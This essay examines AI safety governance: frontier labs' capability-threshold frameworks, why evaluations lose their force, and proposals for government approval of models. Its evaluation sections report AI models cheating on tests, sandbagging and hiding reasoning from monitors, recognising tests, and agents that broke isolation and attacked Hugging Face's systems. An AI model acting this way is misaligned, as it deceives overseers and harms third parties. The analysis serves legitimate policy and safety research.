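# Do slowing AI development, government approval and chip export controls avoid the weaknesses of test-based safety rules?

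## How safety rules tied to tests lose their force

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have published policies on when a model needs extra protection before they train or release it. Governments have begun to write related duties into law. Most of these rules require a company to test what a model can do and use the results to decide which precautions to take. The tests become less useful as models improve, and companies have reserved the right to loosen the rules, or have rewritten them, out of concern about rivals that follow no such rules. Three other measures might avoid these weaknesses: a government body with the power to block a model, a limit on using AI to build its own successors, and export controls on the chips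 that AI needs.

### If a model can do X, then safeguard Y

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A threshold is a level of capability, computing power or risk at which a rule begins to require something. Together they make a conditional rule: if the model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. Anthropic built its first safety policy on this principle in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone create dangerous weapons. Such a model would call for stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Conditional rules were appealing because nobody in 2023 could know which dangers later models would bring, and because such rules demand little of developers until a danger is close.

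OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI). A model counts as High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It counts as Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. If a model has Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and commits to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would suffice.

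OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

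The laws rely on the same practice. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI addresses the Californian and European rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it uses legal thresholds of computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than danger and can determine which models a law covers, but it is a poor guide to what a given model could do in the wrong hands, so the developer still needs evaluations.

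### The treadmill

"Treadmill" is a convenient label for the way such rules can fail. The cycle has four steps:

1. A company or a legislature ties a safety rule to a test.
2. The test stops separating safe models from dangerous ones.
3. A competitor's progress makes the rule costly to keep.
4. The company or legislature relaxes or rewrites the rule, and the new rule starts the cycle again.

A test can fail because a model recognises it and behaves differently, but it can also stop being informative when the model behaves normally. Anthropic gives the example of biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the passes don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because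 such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It cautiously applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has had a similar history. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Later that month, it adopted a new working definition of the threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

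By November, that threshold was only very loosely tied to tests of any actual model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus in which the company declared the threshold met, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, Anthropic had published safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The forecast can also be read to Anthropic's credit, since waiting for a clear test result would have delayed the warning, but it means the company was no longer waiting for a test before declaring the threshold met.

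### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's framework addresses competition in a short section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. OpenAI reasons that another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, which would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI's own safeguards would then reduce risk by less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It summarizes this policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as "we may adjust our requirements".

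OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and weakening its safeguards without telling the public would breach the policy. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. And although it promises to stay more protective than the other developer, its minimum still depends on what the least careful developer does.

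Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. But the clause only gives OpenAI permission, and does not show that OpenAI has ever used it. A smaller provision may matter more day to day. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, so rivals' behaviour counts even when nobody invokes the clause.

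OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework altogether. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite came after OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, and the new rules could be stricter or looser. The same report put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), which gives some idea of the burden a safeguard places on a company whose rivals do without it.

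### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further. Its policy had committed it, whatever other developers did, "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of its changelog. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, 2026, splits that rule into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

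What remains of the pledge is in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that meets the two-years-in-one definition, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their standard, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment covers a careless rival that is close behind, so version 3.0 requires no delay in the case where a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

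Anthropic changed the rule mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

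When Anthropic announced the change, it also said that the ambiguous tests had made the public case for caution less clear and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic had once envisaged for very capable models. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered keeping the pledge in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but decided against this because it thought that doing so would defeat the purpose of the policy.

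Anthropic offers disclosure in place of the pledge. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governance bodies, without needing a regulator's agreement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth in under three years, and it kept the appendix on competitors. Not every revision loosened the policy, and one in April gave the Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

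Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He says people mistook a revisable policy for a binding one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but says that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, is harsher. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He blames the companies for the race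 because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law and did not.

Karnofsky's defence seems factually correct, but it is not very reassuring. If the pledge was always open to revision once rivals declined to follow, it was weakest when people most wanted it to hold.

### Does competition lower standards or raise them?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has mostly improved safety rather than weakened the rules. Companies under pressure to release new models also have strong reasons to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in realistic conversations, with a second model scoring the results. On this measure, misalignment fell sharply during 2025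 even as capabilities rose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but Rinehart makes an exception for xAI. He adds that the trend isn't guaranteed to survive the next large jump in capability.

A further difficulty, which Rinehart does not press, is that developers can adjust a model until its score from these auditors improves. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, values the auditors for this reason, because they supply a metric "to hill-climb on". A score that developers work to improve is a strong candidate for the second step of the treadmill. Competition rewards a well-behaved model because it is a better product, but Rinehart's evidence does not show whether competition also rewards a company for keeping a rule that delays the product.

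Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which good practice spreads because talented people prefer to work where they find it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

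Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 supports him up to a point. The company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic did this nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause. So a company can tighten its practice despite the treadmill's competitive pressure. But these decisions were voluntary, and the executives who made them can reverse them.

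Governments face the same pressure. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of his examples is the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Congress considered in 2025 but did not pass. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Abiri thinks a lead of a few months is not worth permanently giving up safeguards, though how long the American lead lasts is disputed. His argument also implies a weakness in the alternatives to company policies, because a government that takes over a rule from a company has a rival too and may relax the rule to compete.

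### Four questions for any alternative

The history of test-based rules suggests what to ask of a government veto, a limit on self-improvement or a chip control:

1. **What does someone have to observe?** Counting chips is a different task from judging whether a model could help a novice build a weapon.
2. **Can the regulated party change the observation without changing the danger?** A developer that trains a model to score well on an audit may or may not have made it safer.
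3. **Who can relax the rule, and under what pressure?** At OpenAI and Anthropic the answer is the company's own leadership and board, in the middle of a commercial race.
4. **What happens if a rival is free to ignore the rule?** The careful party may lose its lead, or may loosen the rule to keep it, and some rules might slow the rival as well.

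## Why a passed test is weak evidence that a model is safe

A test-based safety rule relies on inferring what a model could do elsewhere from what it did in the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list ways a model could cause harm and, for each one, design a proxy task, a safer or simpler substitute for the dangerous task. For instance, answering questions about why a laboratory procedure failed can stand in for building a biological weapon. The evaluators then try to get the model to do the proxy task. If it can, the developer holds the model back or adds safeguards. If it can't, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability too. A model passes a test of dangerous ability by scoring low and a test of behaviour by behaving well.

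The inference from a passed test to a safe model can go wrong in four ways. The test may be saturated, meaning that every new model scores near the top. The testers may not draw out everything the model can do (weak elicitation). The developer may pick the test, model version or scoring method that suits it. The model may recognise the test or cheat on it.

### Saturation

When two models both score close to the maximum on a test, nobody can tell from the scores whether the newer one is slightly or far more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the model it released in September, has several examples. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests because recent models were scoring near the maximum. On one of the public replacement tests, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the test's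 security flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

A saturated test of dangerous ability flags every model as possibly dangerous, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests, so the developer must either apply the safeguards to all of them or find a better test. In biology, OpenAI has so far applied the safeguards. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests of whether it could help a novice. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them, but it kept the safeguards for High capability in place as a precaution. It has also replaced two tests for the Critical threshold with three new ones, for reasons other than saturation. In one of the old tests, a variable's name let some early versions of the model infer how many answers were correct. The other graded models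 against the predictions of other software instead of laboratory results. Astra stayed below the warning score on all three new tests, but they have no track record showing how often a model that does so turns out to be dangerous.

Scores can also level off well short of 100%, and finding out why takes an audit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden checks test whether it works. OpenAI tracks this kind of skill under its Preparedness Framework. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious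 flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, mostly hidden checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so models had little room left to improve by solving sound problems.

The audit also found the opposite error. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems, which means this material was in their training data. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

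In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken problems, while a team of engineers found 249. Some hidden checks were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

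These benchmarks measure ordinary programming, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the faults. But hundreds of outsiders have worked with SWE-bench, and its faults took years to come out. Developers keep many tests of dangerous knowledge private, partly so that models can't train on them, and similar faults in those tests could go unnoticed for longer.

### Weak elicitation

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI describes its own evaluations this way. The same model might score higher with better instructions, more time, extra tools or further training. Refusing to answer can also lower a model's score without reducing its knowledge.

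Astra's result on one biology test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, and OpenAI set the warning score at 80%, the level of its expert baseline. Astra answered 63% correctly, which is below the warning score and so a pass. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, which is not a pass. OpenAI uses the higher figure because it wants a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation.

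A test's result also depends on how long the test runs. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections and another 12 hours to break into the official release, so it would have passed a test that ended after a day.

Barnett and Thiergart think elicitation is easier to defend for some dangers than for others. To test for misuse, evaluators can give themselves advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, an ordinary criminal probably can't either. It is harder to test whether a model could do harm on its own, because evaluators would have to get close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to confirm that evaluators have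 done so.

### Choices in the developer's hands

Those 60 biology questions also show how much a scoring choice can affect a result. A company in a hurry could count refusals as wrong answers, test an early or heavily restricted version of its model, or report only the tests that come out well. OpenAI's documentation doesn't prove that it did any of this with Astra, and it chose the stricter method for scoring refusals. But it had the discretion to do otherwise. OpenAI itself picked the new biology tests for the Critical threshold, and it set their provisional warning scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra was also far below the warning scores on the two retired tests, so switching tests did not change the verdict this time.

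Outside testers narrow this discretion but don't remove it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage in AI models, had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra.

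A developer can accidentally spoil a test by training the model on situations that closely resemble it. To guard against this, OpenAI built several of its tests of Astra's behaviour after training ended. This rules out training on those tests, but a model may still have learned what tests generally look like.

### Models that cheat

METR mainly measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol got hold of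 the expected answer, which the testers had hidden.

The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

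Counting a cheat as a failure makes the score too low if the model could have done the task honestly but cheated because it was quicker, while counting it as a success makes the score too high if the model could not have done the task honestly. When METR left cheats out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became enormous. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. Because its own test was inconclusive, it relied on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

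Other testers have had the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did because some models copied solutions from the projects' past records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In July 2026, AI agents that were cheating on an OpenAI test of their hacking skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of these agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated,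 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they assumed (wrongly, as far as METR knows) that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The motive is METR's best reading and not an established fact, because there was too much material for people to read, METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. If METR is right, impossible tasks in a benchmark can distort the scores and also give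 a persistent model a reason to go after the scorer. In this case the attempt harmed a company that had no part in the test.

### Models that recognise the test

Astra behaved much better than Sol in the tests that OpenAI ran after the incident. One test placed a tempting but forbidden target next to very hard hacking problems. Sol, without its usual safeguards and at its highest effort setting, attacked the target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

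Such results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Testers usually look for this evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo saw very little misbehaviour from Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had so little time.

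In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So the awareness Astra expressed does not explain the improvement, but awareness it left out of its written reasoning might. OpenAI's other findings are less reassuring about that possibility.

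Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. Testers measure how well a model can control its own chain of thought by giving it arbitrary rules for writing it, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of the test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. A monitor also has less to read when a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

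OpenAI also tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose. It told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

As OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out, most of these results come from tests in which staff told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what it can do when asked, not of what it would do unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When staff ordered Astra to attack the forbidden target, monitors that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every attack. One result is harder to set aside because staff did not ask Astra to hide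 anything. When they ordered an attack and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor caught fewer of the attacks.

METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Astra has fewer visible faults and is harder to monitor. It may be better aligned, as OpenAI believes. METR thinks testing before release can't show which explanation is right, and that an outsider would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

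### What a pass is worth, and what a fail is worth

These invented numbers illustrate how much evaluation awareness can matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and passes every safe one. Then 910 models pass, and 10 of those are dangerous. A model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test, which is a useful result.

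Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do. Fifty dangerous models pass because they recognise the test, and the test misses five of the other fifty. So 955 models pass, 55 of them dangerous, and a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, about five times the 1.1% without recognition. If dangerous models always recognised the test, all 1,000 models would pass and the chance would be 10%, the same as before the test. A developer that didn't know about the recognition would still report 1.1%. Nobody knows the real values of any of these numbers, including how many models are dangerous.

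Defenders of testing make a good point that even a flawed test can be worth running, because it still uncovers dangers when a model fails it. In the illustration, every model that fails is dangerous, whether or not dangerous models can recognise the test, because we generously assumed that the test never fails a safe one. If it instead wrongly failed one safe model in twenty, and dangerous models still recognised it half the time, a fail would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 50%, while a pass would lower it only to 6%.

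Hacking tests of OpenAI's model Astra show that one group of testers can miss an ability that another finds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI concluded in its system card, using automated tests and expert assessments, that Astra meets this threshold. It tightened security and monitoring before release, including for use inside the company. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts had watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. One demonstrated break-in establishes that a model has the ability, even if other testers repeatedly fail to produce one.

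Evaluation awareness can also make a failed test weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. The UK's AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the world might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the details. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the world was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI is still investigating, and notes that in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

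### Stated assumptions and poor proxies

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind a claim that a model is safe because it passed a test. Three of these assumptions concern the model being tested. The evaluators must have thought of every way it could cause harm. Any model able to cause that harm must also be able to pass the proxy tasks, because a low score proves little if the model has another route to the same harm. And the evaluators must have got the model to show its full ability. Predictions about the next model require further assumptions. Developers often plan to stop when they see an early warning ability, which only works if that ability appears before the dangerous one, and early enough for somebody to notice it.

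Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish these assumptions with a justification for each, as far as it is safe to do so, and that independent experts review them. Regulators could halt development if a test revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. The proposal would have been useful for Astra's biology results, where the verdict on one test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. But Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions can't be justified today for models that act on their own, so a regulator that applied the standard literally would have to stop a good deal of frontier development immediately. If it accepted weaker justifications, someone would have to decide how weak is too weak, under the same competitive pressure as before.

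Lawyers know a more general form of this problem, which arises when a rule regulates a proxy for a harm instead of the harm itself. Legislatures set speed limits because speed is easy to measure and dangerous driving is hard to define. A speed limit is over-inclusive when it catches a careful driver on an empty road, and under-inclusive when it misses a drunk driver below the limit. Lawmakers accept some of these errors in return for a rule that is clear and cheap to enforce. But the rule fails if the people it governs can change the proxy without changing the harm. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise a test without its developer intending it.

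A rule that requires safeguards only above a certain test score doesn't cover dangerous models that score below it. Such a rule also goes out of date faster than a speed limit, because a given score can mean something different with each new model, while a car at a given speed is about as dangerous this year as last year. If a legislature writes a particular test into law, it may have to amend the law whenever that test stops being a good measure of danger. If it leaves the choice of test open, whoever chooses the test gets the discretion that developers have now.

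## Government approval before release

Requiring government approval moves that discretion from the developer to a public body, which gains the legal power to approve, delay or block the training, internal use or release of a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the strict form, which they call approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling it. The regulator needs the data as a basis for any refusal, and if it had no power to refuse, it would only be collecting information.

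A law that requires approval must specify whether the agency's staff, private firms licensed by the agency, or the developer under supervision will run the tests. It must also specify who bears the burden of proof. An ambiguous result leads to release if the agency must show that a model is dangerous, but to delay if the developer must show that it is safe. Results for frontier models are often ambiguous, so the burden of proof could determine the outcome in more cases than the tests do. The law can require approval before a large training run, before the company's own staff start using the model (internal deployment), or before public release. It should also specify whether the agency can withdraw an approval, and on what grounds.

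### Aircraft or drugs?

Supporters of government approval usually model it on one of two American agencies. One is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for something like the FDA for AI in 2023, and Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, compared AI approval to drug approval in May 2026. The other is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and is the main model for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human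 control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

Amodei had earlier thought such a law was premature. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so he feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. He supported disclosure laws instead. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

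Regulators can know more in advance about an aircraft than about a drug. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and then bend a real wing until it breaks, so the FAA can check a design against published standards. The FDA relies on trials in people because nobody can tell from a molecule's structure how many patients it will harm. A frontier model is more like a drug, because its developers can't work out from its weights what it will do in every situation. Amodei's proposal takes its legal form from aviation, but its regulator would have to judge models the way the FDA judges drugs, mainly by observing what they do.

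### What makes drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell list a stable product among the conditions that drug approval depends on. A molecule is the same for every patient, so a regulator can pool results from thousands of them. But AI developers and their customers keep changing models through further training, new tools and new safeguards. Each change can alter the risk, and someone has to decide which changes create a new product that needs a new approval.

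Regulators also need to know roughly what can go wrong and how often. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and have standard ways to measure it. AI has no settled list of harms, let alone probabilities for them. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, but testers tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

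The regulator also has to see what firms are doing. Drug companies register their trials, and insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine at scale. Even so, once a product is on sale, companies can neglect the work a regulator asked for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Banking supervision is more intensive. US government agencies had over 60,000 bank examiners as of 2022, and nobody watches AI developers that closely. But frontier training uses so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it and few companies can afford it, which would help a regulator.

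Unlike an experimental drug, which usually harms nobody while it sits unused, an AI model can do harm before release if thieves steal its weights or its developer uses it carelessly. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also approve large training runs and some kinds of modification.

Drug approval also relies on a condition that regulators never have to think about, which is that a drug cannot detect that it is being tested. Patients may respond to knowing they are in a trial, and researchers use placebos to correct for this, but they have no equivalent correction for an AI model that behaves well because it has detected the test.

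Time is a problem too. Amodei estimates that a typical drug candidate takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. No AI company would wait that long, and by then the model would be obsolete. AI regulators would have to decide within weeks, while knowing less about the harms of a model than the FDA knows about those of a drug.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, and they expect some of the missing conditions to develop with experience. They also identify an incentive in drug regulation that applies well to AI. Drug companies make most of their money from their newest products, so they want the regulator to trust them when they next apply. AI companies depend at least as much on their newest models, so a developer that misled an agency about one model would risk the approval of its next.

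### The powers governments already have

The United States has no general approval law for AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that, according to S&P Global (2026), directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary system. Under this system, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses frontier models for the government. By the time of the order, Anthropic had been cooperating with US government partners on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

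Little about this system is public. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the order's standards for evaluating models are apparently classified. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

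The order gives developers an option, but the government can press them to use it, and McGuire calls the regime "kind of mandatory". Asked in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

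Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission has to find the problem and act after release.

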